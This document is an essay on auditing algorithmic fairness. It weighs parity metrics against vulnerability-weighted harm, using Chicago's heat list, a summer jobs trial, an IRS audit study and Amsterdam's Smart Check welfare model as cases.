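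Fazelpour and Lipton also point out that auditors usually compare only legally protected groups, such as those defined by race or sex. An employer who marks people down for their height or weight may treat them unfairly without affecting any of those comparisons. The comparisons also leave out people who live alone. The remedy is to compare more groups, and an auditor can adopt stratified reporting without taking a side on care ethics.

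Other gaps are harder to fill by adding rows to a table. A disparity between two groups may come from the agency's own software, from doctors who wrote poorer notes for one group, or from decades of unequal schooling. The metric is the same in each case. It doesn't show who caused the disparity or what the agency, as the current decision-maker, ought to do about it. Relational responsibility is supposed to answer both questions. Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility theorems in the same way. On their reading, the theorems leave open whether fairness is possible, but show that one decision-maker, which controls only its own predictions, cannot use them to undo every inequality that other people and institutions have produced.

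### A heat list and a summer job

In 2019 the philosopher Peter Asaro compared two programmes in Chicago that aimed to reduce gun violence by finding the people most at risk of it. He described one as treating these people as threats and the other as caring for them.

The first was the police department's Strategic Subject List, which officers called the heat list. A researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology built its model from police records, including people's arrests, the crimes in which they had been victims, and the records of people arrested with them. The model combined the risk of shooting someone and the risk of being shot into one prediction. According to Asaro, many officers assumed everyone on the list was a likely offender. Police visited people to tell them they were on the list and could expect closer attention. After a shooting, officers sometimes used the list to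 round up suspects. The Daily Herald reported that outreach workers joined some visits, but also that police used the scores to choose people for targeted busts.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated a 2013 pilot of the list, which then held 426 names. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and separately modelled the citywide trend in homicides. Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of becoming the victim of a shooting or homicide, and the citywide analysis found no benefit either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used it as a source of leads. According to Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system*, the police objected that the study covered only their earliest model and did not evaluate its predictions.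 That objection is fair for later versions, but better predictions alone would not have changed how officers used the list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* later criticised both the predictions and their use, citing unreliable scores, improperly trained officers and a lack of controls.

The second programme, One Summer Plus, offered teenagers a summer job. Heller (2014), in *Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth*, tested it in a randomised trial with 1,634 applicants from 13 schools in violent neighbourhoods. A lottery gave 730 of them the offer of eight weeks' part-time work at the minimum wage, in jobs such as camp counsellor or office assistant, with an adult mentor. Half of this group spent ten of their 25 paid hours a week learning to manage emotions and conflict. Over the next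 16 months, police made about five arrests for violent crime per 100 young people in the group with job offers and about nine per 100 in the control group, or 43% fewer. Most of the reduction came after the jobs had ended, so the programme did more than keep teenagers busy. Arrests for other kinds of crime did not change significantly, and the lessons had no measurable effect beyond that of the job.

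The two programmes assessed risk less similarly than Asaro thought. He saw the main difference between them in what they did with their assessments, but the police model ranked individuals by their records and associates, while the jobs programme chose schools and then invited applications. Heller's participants had volunteered, and only about a fifth had ever been arrested. The two evaluations also used different designs and measured different outcomes. Heller gives good evidence that a summer job reduced violence among these applicants, and Saunders and colleagues give weaker evidence that the police list protected nobody. Neither study shows what would have happened if the city had offered jobs to the 426 people on the list. The city could have found out by offering jobs to a random half of them and comparing that half with the rest.

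Neither study set out to test a parity metric, so comparing them cannot show that parity is a bad one. The comparison is more useful for showing how the purpose of a list affects what its racial composition means. About 95% of Heller's applicants were Black, in a city where roughly a third of residents are. If the police had drawn up a list of suspects with that composition, many people would suspect discrimination, but a list of job offers with identical selection rates could mean that help was reaching the neighbourhoods with the most violence.

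The harm an error does also depends on what follows the prediction. Saunders and colleagues note that even someone at "very high risk" might have only a 1% chance a year of involvement in a homicide, so almost everyone on such a list would be a false positive in any given year. Some scholars defend targeting such people anyway, because they think wrongly flagging someone does less harm than missing a future offender. This is plausible if the person flagged is offered a summer job, which does little harm to a teenager who would never have hurt anyone, but much less plausible if police come to their door. An auditor who examined only the score could not tell these two situations apart.

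### Equality by making people worse off

So far the criticisms concern what a parity metric omits. The levelling-down objection concerns what can happen when an organisation tries to satisfy one. Suppose that an earlier version of the home-care software made fewer mistakes in group A, and the agency then "corrected" it:

| | Wrongly flagged in A, of 500 who need every hour | Wrongly flagged in B, of 800 who need every hour |
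|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
| After | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |

The agency closed a gap of ten percentage points by taking hours from 50 more people, without restoring any to people in B. An auditor who arrived after the change would find equal false positive rates and have no way of knowing how the agency had equalized them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. He aimed it at people who value equality for its own sake, who would apparently have to say that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even if it restored nobody's sight. In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued that many technical methods for making machine learning fair level down, because they narrow the gap between groups by worsening performance for the group that had been doing better.

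A defender of parity can reply that equality is one aim among several. The 50 extra wrongful cuts are a strong reason against the change, and an agency that cares about accuracy as well as parity would reject it. The auditor can also reveal levelling down by publishing the number of errors in each group before and after any change. These are good replies, but a defender who makes them concedes that nobody should judge a system by the gap alone.

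Stratified reporting runs the same risk if the agency treats equal rates as a target. An agency told to equalise wrongful cuts between clients with and without help at home could do so by cutting the hours of more people like Ruth. A total weighted by vulnerability cannot be improved this way, because every additional wrongful cut raises it. Parfit's priority view, his alternative to equality, also does not count levelling down as an improvement. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and that gaps between people do not matter in themselves. Anyone who finds the levelling-down objection decisive therefore has some reason to prefer a weighted total to a parity metric.

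Closing a gap can also help the wrong members of the disadvantaged group. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a test on real admissions data from a computer science graduate programme. The model had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex directly. It did this partly by favouring applicants in subfields that women had historically chosen more often, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied in subfields with few women, such as machine learning, lost out, although they would have done the most to change the balance there.

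### What a group comparison can reveal

Some injustices are visible only in aggregate. Daniel can tell from his own experience that the agency made a mistake, but not whether it makes that mistake twice as often with Black clients as with white ones. His caseworker may not know either, since she sees only her own clients. An inquiry that examines one relationship at a time, however attentively, could miss the pattern. A gap in error rates doesn't prove discrimination, because it may have other causes, but it is a reason to investigate.

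A parity metric also makes it harder for the agency to make judgements that suit itself. The auditor must still choose which groups to compare and which rate to use, but she doesn't have to decide who is fragile. If an audit gave extra weight to dependence, the agency could improve its result by recording that Daniel has a helpful neighbour. Even an honest assessor would need a scale for vulnerability, and that scale might be biased.

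Outsiders can often obtain the data they need to check parity. ProPublica's journalists tested COMPAS using defendants' scores, race and later arrests. They could not have looked up which defendants would leave a sick parent alone if jailed. Care ethicists have good reason to want that information, but an audit that requires it will usually need the cooperation of the organisation being audited.

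A group comparison exposed an unmet need in American health care. Many hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial score that one large hospital used to choose patients for its programme. The developers had trained the score to predict how much each patient's care would cost. It seemed fair by that standard, since care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

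Obermeyer and colleagues then found that, at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The score predicted spending, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the score underestimated Black patients' illness. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the disparity disappeared, the Black share of those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

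The comparison led people to notice a need that the hospital had missed, which is close to what Tronto means by attentiveness. Comparing groups therefore does not seem inherently hostile to care. But the comparison succeeded only because the researchers chose to measure illness. If they had checked the score against cost, the developers' own target, they would have found rough parity and might have stopped there. Someone had to ask what the programme was for and what its patients needed, which are the kind of questions Birhane and Cummins want people to ask first.

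### Parity as evidence and parity as a goal

Fazelpour and Lipton themselves call parity metrics useful diagnostics that can alert people to disparities worth investigating. Most of the criticisms above are compatible with that use. The example of the judge who refuses everyone parole is a reason to report the rates themselves as well as the gap between them. The heat list example is a reason to find out what happens to people after they are flagged, and moral distance is a reason to talk to some of the clients who lost hours. An auditor could do all of this and still calculate the false positive rates for groups A and B.

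Levelling down and the admissions example count against parity itself only when an organisation treats equal rates as sufficient or pursues them whatever the consequences. They give a regulator reason not to reward an agency merely for closing the gap, but they don't give an auditor reason to stop measuring it.

A good parity result may still make a bad system look acceptable. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring company Pymetrics, which used a single parity metric to support the claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Adding more measures to the audit will not satisfy critics who think that some systems should not exist, because a longer audit may make such a system look even more respectable. But any certificate carries this risk. A company could just as easily advertise a low vulnerability-weighted total, which outsiders would find harder to check than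 a parity metric.

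## What changes in the arithmetic when harms are weighted

An auditor who wants Daniel's lost hours to count for more than Ruth's needs a rule for adding up harms. The simplest is total weighted harm:

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The sum H covers everyone whose hours the software wrongly cut. For each person, s is the severity of the cut and w is the vulnerability weight. A lower H is better. If every weight and every severity is one, H is the number of wrongful cuts.

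Weighting harms requires more than ranking them by severity. An auditor who knows only that a day in bed is worse than a late breakfast cannot add the two together, because she doesn't know how many late breakfasts equal a day in bed. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles every system's total and leaves their order unchanged. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes the same point about benefit–cost analysis, in which economists add up a policy's gains and losses in money and sometimes give more weight to those of poorer people.

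### Two systems that parity cannot separate

Suppose the agency is choosing between two systems, X and Y. Groups A and B again have 1,000 clients each, but their base rates are now equal. In each group, 500 clients need every hour, and 100 of those 500 depend wholly on the agency, as Daniel does. System X wrongly cuts the hours of 100 people in each group, 10 of them wholly dependent. System Y wrongly cuts the hours of 80 in each group, 40 of them wholly dependent.

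Both systems satisfy parity, with a false positive rate of 20% in each group under X and 16% in each group under Y. An auditor who looked only at these rates would recommend Y. Suppose severity is one for everyone, and each wholly dependent person, meaning someone with no other help, has a weight of w while everyone else has a weight of one. Across the two groups, X wrongly cuts 20 wholly dependent people and 180 others, and Y wrongly cuts 80 of each.

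| Weight on a dependent person | Total for X (180 + 20w) | Total for Y (80 + 80w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 160 |
| 5/3 | 213 | 213 |
| 2 | 220 | 240 |
| 5 | 280 | 480 |

Switching from X to Y would spare 100 people like Ruth and harm 60 more people like Daniel. The two totals are equal when 60w = 100, so the ranking flips at w = 5/3. The auditor therefore only needs to know whether the right weight is above or below 5/3. The auditors who favour weights of two and five disagreed earlier about trading one cut like Daniel's for three like Ruth's, but here both would choose X. Publishing the flip point along with the totals lets readers see whether their disagreement about weights changes the ranking.

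Some methods try to avoid exact numbers. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks the severity of AI incidents by who suffers them, and its results stay the same whether harm to the general public is scored as nine or ten. That makes a measure more robust, but a ranking alone could not settle the choice between X and Y. Knowing that Daniel's cut is worse than Ruth's only shows that w is above one, and the choice depends on whether w is above 5/3.

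### A low total with a lopsided distribution

A third program, Z, wrongly cuts the hours of 5 people in group A and 55 in group B, none of them wholly dependent. Its total is 60, the lowest of the three at any weight of one or more. But its false positive rate is 11% in group B, compared with 1% in group A.

Both groups still fare better under Z than under X or Y, and choosing X to get equal rates would be levelling down. But the weighted total gives nobody a reason to ask why B has 55 of the 60 errors. A program that wrongly cut 30 people in each group would also score 60. Because the total doesn't show how errors are divided between the groups, weighting by dependence cannot replace a parity metric.

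Foulds and Pan argue in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* that the difference matters because unfair treatment elsewhere in society often shapes the data that software learns from, so a gap between groups may carry an older injustice into a new decision. They also describe the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. An auditor who applied that rule to Z could still miss the problem. Among clients who need every hour, 99% in A keep them all and 89% in B do. Z passes because 89 is 90% of 99. The disparity is obvious only when the auditor compares the error rates, which are 1% in A and 11% in B.

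### Counting dependence twice

So far every cut has had a severity of one. Suppose the auditor visits clients, finds that people like Daniel spent the day in bed, and scores their cuts as three. With all weights at one, the totals become 180 + 60 = 240 for X and 80 + 240 = 320 for Y. X has the lower total because the severity score already includes Daniel's dependence. If the auditor then applies a vulnerability weight of two, each such cut counts as six, and she needs a separate reason for the doubling.

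Economists face this problem when they weight monetary gains and losses. *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) separates two kinds of weight that others often merge. Utility-weights correct for the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Equity-weights express extra moral concern for the poor person's welfare, beyond the size of the gain or loss. In the home-care case, a severity score acts as a utility-weight, and a further vulnerability weight is an equity-weight. Parfit's priority view, which favours the worse off, would justify this vulnerability weight. The idea that an agency wrongs a person more deeply when he has nowhere else to turn might also justify it.

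Acland and Greenberg would leave equity-weights out of the analysis because they regard the weights as moral judgements that accountable decision-makers should make. They also object that readers can't tell from a merged number what has changed. If the home-care total fell by 100, the agency might have harmed fewer people, or it might have harmed the same number of people, but less dependent ones. They would instead report welfare and its distribution separately.

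Acland and Greenberg treat utility-weights as a technical matter, but Hammitt argues that no objective method can establish how much more a dollar means to one person than to another. Economists can ask people to rate their lives from zero to ten, for example, but they must then assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Hammitt seems right, and severity scores also depend on judgment. Somebody has to decide that a day in bed is three times as bad as a day of relying on a daughter. This makes it more useful to report severity scores and moral weights separately, so that readers can challenge each on its own.

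Welfare-based weights may also favour people whom a care ethicist would not expect them to favour. Hammitt concludes that, among people with equal incomes, weights should probably be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left. His weights apply to money, not to hours of care. Even so, an agency with many elderly clients should check whom any borrowed weights would favour.

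### Dependent people as another parity group

A simpler suggestion is to treat dependent people as one more group and require the same error rate for them as for everyone else, so the auditor would need no weights.

Suppose that system V, like X, wrongly cuts 100 people in each group, but that 20 of V's 100 are wholly dependent. V then makes mistakes about 20 of the 100 dependent people who need every hour and 80 of the 400 others. Both rates are 20%, so V achieves exact parity between dependent people and the others. X's rates are 10% for dependent people and 22.5% for the others, so it fails the parity test. The two systems make the same number of mistakes, but X makes half as many about people like Daniel. X therefore does less weighted harm whenever a mistake about a dependent person counts for more than a mistake about someone else.

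Equal error rates are a good standard only when an error does about the same harm in both groups. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) showed that the standard parity metrics rest on this assumption. They broke each metric down into four moral choices: how much a decision helps or harms a person, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim to a good outcome, and what pattern a just distribution should follow. An auditor who compares false positive rates in the home-care case has decided that every wrongful flag does the same harm, that A and B are the relevant groups, that only clients who need every hour have a claim, and that justice means equality.

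Weighting harms by severity changes what equality requires. If a cut is five times as severe for a dependent person, equal expected harm would allow the software to make wrongful cuts for 4% of dependent people if it made them for 20% of the others. Separate error rates for dependent people are still well worth publishing, but it is a mistake to make equal rates the goal.

### Parity as one theory of justice among several

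Baumann and colleagues also replaced equality with other patterns. Under maximin, which they take from John Rawls, the best system is the one under which the worse-off group does best, even if a gap remains. A prioritarian rule multiplies the worse-off group's average outcome by a number k greater than one, then adds the groups' outcomes together. A sufficientarian rule requires every group's average outcome to reach a minimum. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) similarly draws on Rawls for its bank-lending metric, the absolute financial position of the marginalised group.

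Baumann and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical cancer drug that causes bad side effects in some patients, more often in a minority group. Over the following year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment is worthwhile for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats those above that level. Equal treatment rates would require it to treat more minority patients, including some with, say, a 30% chance of avoiding side effects. Treating these patients would improve the metric but raise their expected loss from 0.4 years to 0.56, even though the metric is meant to protect them.

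This framework shows that parity is one moral position among several, and that an auditor who chooses it should be able to defend it. It is less helpful in Daniel's case. The weight k applies to whichever demographic group is doing worse, and the two groups do equally badly under X and Y, so only the severity scores affect the choice between them. k does matter in judging Z, because with any k above one, a program that wrongly cuts 30 people in each group scores better than one that cuts 5 in one group and 55 in the other. Weighting disadvantaged groups is therefore different from weighting dependent individuals, and an audit could do both. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that benefit and harm are difficult to measure in practice.

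### A severity term in tax audits

Tax officials face a similar choice between counting errors and measuring their size. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines this choice in how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns to inspect. Vertical equity is the principle of giving people in different circumstances appropriately different treatment. In 2014 the IRS inspected the lowest earners more often than anyone except people earning nearly $1 million, although random checks had found that high earners misreported more often and by larger amounts.

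Even at equal inspection rates, low-income taxpayers would bear a heavier burden, because the IRS often freezes their refunds while it checks their returns, and many of them need the money for rent. So the researchers tested several alternatives on about 72,000 randomly selected inspections from 2010 to 2014. Each model picked the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, or about 1.1 million people a year. The results below come from random forest models with different targets and constraints.

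| What the model predicted | Constraint | Revenue found | Inspections of compliant taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone misreported | None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Whether someone misreported | Equal inspection rates across incomes | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Whether someone misreported | Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Whether someone misreported | Equal true and false positive rates | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
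| Whether someone misreported | Inspection rate never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| How much they misreported | None | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The unconstrained yes-or-no model concentrated inspections on low and middle earners, whose misreporting was easier to predict. Two of the three parity constraints eliminated most of the revenue, and none fully achieved its intended equality when the model had to choose a fixed number of people. Predicting the amount of misreporting instead moved inspections towards high earners and more than tripled the revenue, but it also raised the number of compliant people inspected from roughly 39,000 to 262,000. As in the choice between X and Y, the system with more mistakes may be preferable if they fall on people who can better bear them. But Black and colleagues measured what taxpayers owed and what inspections cost the IRS, not the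 burden of inspections on taxpayers, so the study cannot show that total harm fell.

The IRS's budget mattered as much as its model. Inspecting someone in the top tenth of earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest inspections, many of which the IRS does by mail. When the researchers capped spending at $125 million and chose the inspections with the best return per dollar, nearly all of them fell on low earners again. A home-care agency has a similar incentive if the clients who depend on it most are also the least able to appeal.

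### Weights, rankings, floors and separate figures

A weighted total is one way to take dependence into account. An auditor could instead protect the worst-off first, comparing systems by how many wholly dependent people they harm and considering everyone else only to break ties. She could set a harm floor, such as a requirement that no wholly dependent person lose hours by mistake. Or she could publish separate figures for each level of dependence and leave the judgement to others.

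| Rule | Verdict on X, Y and Z | What the auditor must know | How an agency could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | Z is best; X beats Y if w is above 5/3 | How severe each error was, and each person's weight | Record help that clients don't have |
| Worst-off first | Z, then X, then Y | Who is worst off, and how outcomes rank | Define the worst-off narrowly and neglect the rest |
| Harm floor | Z passes; X and Y fail | Which outcomes are unacceptable, and whether anyone suffered one | Keep people barely above the floor |
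| Stratified reporting | No verdict | Which level of dependence each client belongs to | Draw wide categories that mix Daniel with people who have help |

An agency could improve its result under any of these rules by turning away people like Daniel, since it cannot wrongly cut the hours of someone it doesn't serve. The auditor should therefore check who leaves the programme and whom the agency refuses.

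Choosing well-founded weights requires a lot of information. Fleurbaey and Abi-Rafeh, in *The Use of Distributional Weights in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, suggest that simple indexes of well-being may be a more practical basis. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* finds no easy way to set the weights. Political changes can also disrupt weighting. Hammitt describes how the US government issued guidance in 2023 that allowed it in benefit–cost analysis, then revoked the guidance in 2025. Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, argues that weighting is nevertheless now practical for many federal agencies. That may be true of income, which governments often have on file. Few agencies have comparable records of who would get a client out of bed if the aide didn't come, and measuring who is vulnerable raises further problems.

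Protecting the worst-off first requires only a ranking, not weights. A weighted total becomes this rule as w grows without limit, so its results can be extreme. A system that wrongly cut the hours of 19 wholly dependent people and all 800 of the others who need every hour would rank above X, which wrongly cuts the hours of 20 and 180.

Strict ranking can also widen gaps between demographic groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used shelter figures from a large North American city to compare two ways of allocating housing to families and single adults. If only 5% of people could get housing and families always came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would receive it, which the researchers describe as a 26% better chance for refugees. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, a split the researchers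 chose arbitrarily, would halve that advantage to 13%.

Moon and Guha's weights are quotas, which guarantee each category a share, so this result doesn't show that vulnerability weights would have the same moderating effect. If a housing place prevented the same amount of harm for everyone before weighting, an agency minimising total weighted harm would house every family before any single adult, even if it weighted families only slightly more. To get the smaller gap, the agency would need a quota or a parity check.

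A harm floor does not use averages, unlike the sufficientarian rule that Baumann and colleagues describe, which applies to each group's average. Suppose a cut has a severity of five for dependent people and one for others. Averaged over the 500 people in each group who need every hour, the harm under system Y is 0.48 per person. Y would pass a limit of 0.5 although it wrongly cuts the hours of 80 wholly dependent people. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, apply a stricter test, under which the system's decision about each person must be close to what a trusted auditor would have decided. They proved that a system that passes also comes close to parity, provided that the auditor's own decisions do. A floor gives no such guarantee because it forbids only the worst outcomes. It also doesn't help to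 choose between X and Y, since both fail it.

Stratified reporting works poorly with small numbers. If the auditor reassessed a random 50 of the 500 people in a group who need every hour, about ten would be wholly dependent, and under X only about one of those would have suffered a wrongful cut, which is too few to estimate a rate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, that auditing a rare group takes more work unless the auditor can draw records directly from it. To do that here, she would need a list of dependent clients.

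Stratified figures are still the best place to start, because an auditor can calculate the other measures from them but not the reverse. An auditor who knows that X wrongly cuts 20 dependent people and 180 others can apply a preferred weight or count breaches of the floor, but can do neither knowing only that X scored 280. Separate figures for each demographic group also help when the agency tries to fix a problem. One common fix is to give some people's records more weight when training the software. In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that this could shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates, and it recommends examining each group's error rates as well as parity metrics.

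### Whether care can be a number

Many people who accept that Daniel's cut is worse than Ruth's will still dislike calling it five times as bad. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) reports that practitioners in many fields doubt whether well-defined metrics can capture fairness at all. One complained that fairness software makes "everything look clear-cut". Shakeri's *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a more radical criticism, drawing on Heidegger to argue that fairness methods "improve calculation without questioning the primacy of calculation itself", and that a common scale excludes whatever cannot be compared. On this view, weighting harms by vulnerability only elaborates the mistake it was meant to correct, because it still puts all harms on one scale.

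The usual reply is that an auditor who refuses to choose weights still applies them, because an unweighted count gives everyone a weight of one. Acland and Greenberg illustrate this with a policy that gives a corporate lawyer a benefit worth $100 and costs a custodial worker $90. An unweighted analysis shows a net benefit of $10, and they expect many people to find that conclusion repugnant. Similarly, an auditor who prefers Y to X because it makes 40 fewer mistakes has assumed that a wrongful cut to Daniel's hours matters less than 5/3 times as much as a wrongful cut to Ruth's.

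This is a good answer to anyone who thinks plain error rates are neutral. It doesn't refute someone who rejects all totals, as Gilligan's interviewee might. She could insist on a harm floor, or read the stratified figures and talk to the clients before deciding. The agency will still have to choose a program, and if it picks X, an economist can say it behaved as though w were at least 5/3. But the agency may have picked X because it had promised Daniel that an aide would come every morning, without supposing that enough people in Ruth's position would have outweighed him.

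## Amsterdam's welfare model, a case audited for parity

Smart Check, unlike the hypothetical systems X, Y and Z, was a real model. Amsterdam developed it from 2019 to 2023 to select welfare applications for investigation, and tested it for parity before and during live use. During development, the city agreed to give journalists the model's code, and it shared several versions of the model with them. Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis. The wider story is in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

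Amsterdam had reason to be careful. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam had scored welfare recipients with a model that used 315 variables. Lighthouse found the model biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and the city admitted that it had never tested for such bias. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Rotterdam could have seen the problem before using the model, because the model's indicators included language courses, household composition and past partners.

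### Fifteen features and 3,400 old cases

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who used to investigate fraud himself, told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

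The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, the model could learn the same bias from features that did not include nationality. Amsterdam's list of variables looked fairly harmless, unlike Rotterdam's, which might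 have been enough on its own to raise concern.

### The choice of false positive share

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) advises developers to compare false negatives if a model leads to help and false positives if it leads to punishment. The handbook treats fraud prediction as punitive.

For Smart Check, the city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of people in a group who are wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and it rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also more practical, because an auditor can calculate it by rechecking only the flagged applications, while the false positive rate also requires a verdict on people whom nobody investigated.

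Lighthouse gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Lighthouse obtained counts from the training and test data, a trial on recent applications and the live pilot, but does not state which of these the figures describe. The training and test data are the most likely source, because the rates imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, which is plausible for a set of past investigations but not for ordinary applicants. The attribution is uncertain, however, because the gap in false positive share is close to the one Lighthouse reports for the trial.

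The city measured disparity by false positive share, which made the gap look smaller than it was for people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse than Dutch ones by that measure, but 70% worse by false positive rate. Even if the city had met its goal exactly, bringing the non-Dutch share down to 13.70% with the same base rates, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate, against 26% of such Dutch applicants. By false discovery rate, non-Dutch applicants fared better, since flags on them were more often correct. A city that wanted to defend its model could have published that figure alone, so Amsterdam deserves some credit for choosing a measure that its model failed.

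### Reweighting, and the parents nobody tested

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

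The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose past cases had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. Afterwards the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal, but the gap in false discovery rates had grown. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

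Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was not persuaded and warned that a system could treat migrants equally overall and still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly. The city's own handbook contains a similar warning about people who belong to several vulnerable groups. Lighthouse could not determine whether this had happened, because the city supplied counts for only one characteristic at a time.

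Those counts did include parents, at Lighthouse's request. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and reweighting widened the gap. Lighthouse calls such trade-offs between groups unavoidable, but the incompatibility theorems concern trade-offs between fairness measures rather than groups, and the city had tried to correct only for nationality. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children".

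This omission is surprising after the childcare scandal. It may be partly because the handbook's list of protected characteristics includes pregnancy and civil status but not parenthood. A parity metric can detect bias against parents if someone compares them with non-parents. Care ethics gives auditors a reason to consider parents early, because a late payment to a parent also delays support for the children who depend on that parent.

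### The pilot reverses the bias

The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. Applicants could opt out, but none did. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about a quarter. Çapkurt teaches law at Leiden and is vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project.

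When the model flagged an applicant, an employee went through a checklist of six questions before any investigation began. The questions included whether the most important data gave a clear sign of irregularity and whether the applicant lived in supported housing. Some wrongly flagged people may therefore never have heard about it, while others may have had a stranger looking round their home, but the parity figures count each case as one error.

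The bias had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged too many people overall. Lighthouse attributes the excess to a threshold set too low, which the city could have raised, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. An unbiased model would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could not measure moderate bias very precisely.

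Accounts of the pilot differ on how well the model worked. According to Lighthouse, it mostly produced more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's side, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

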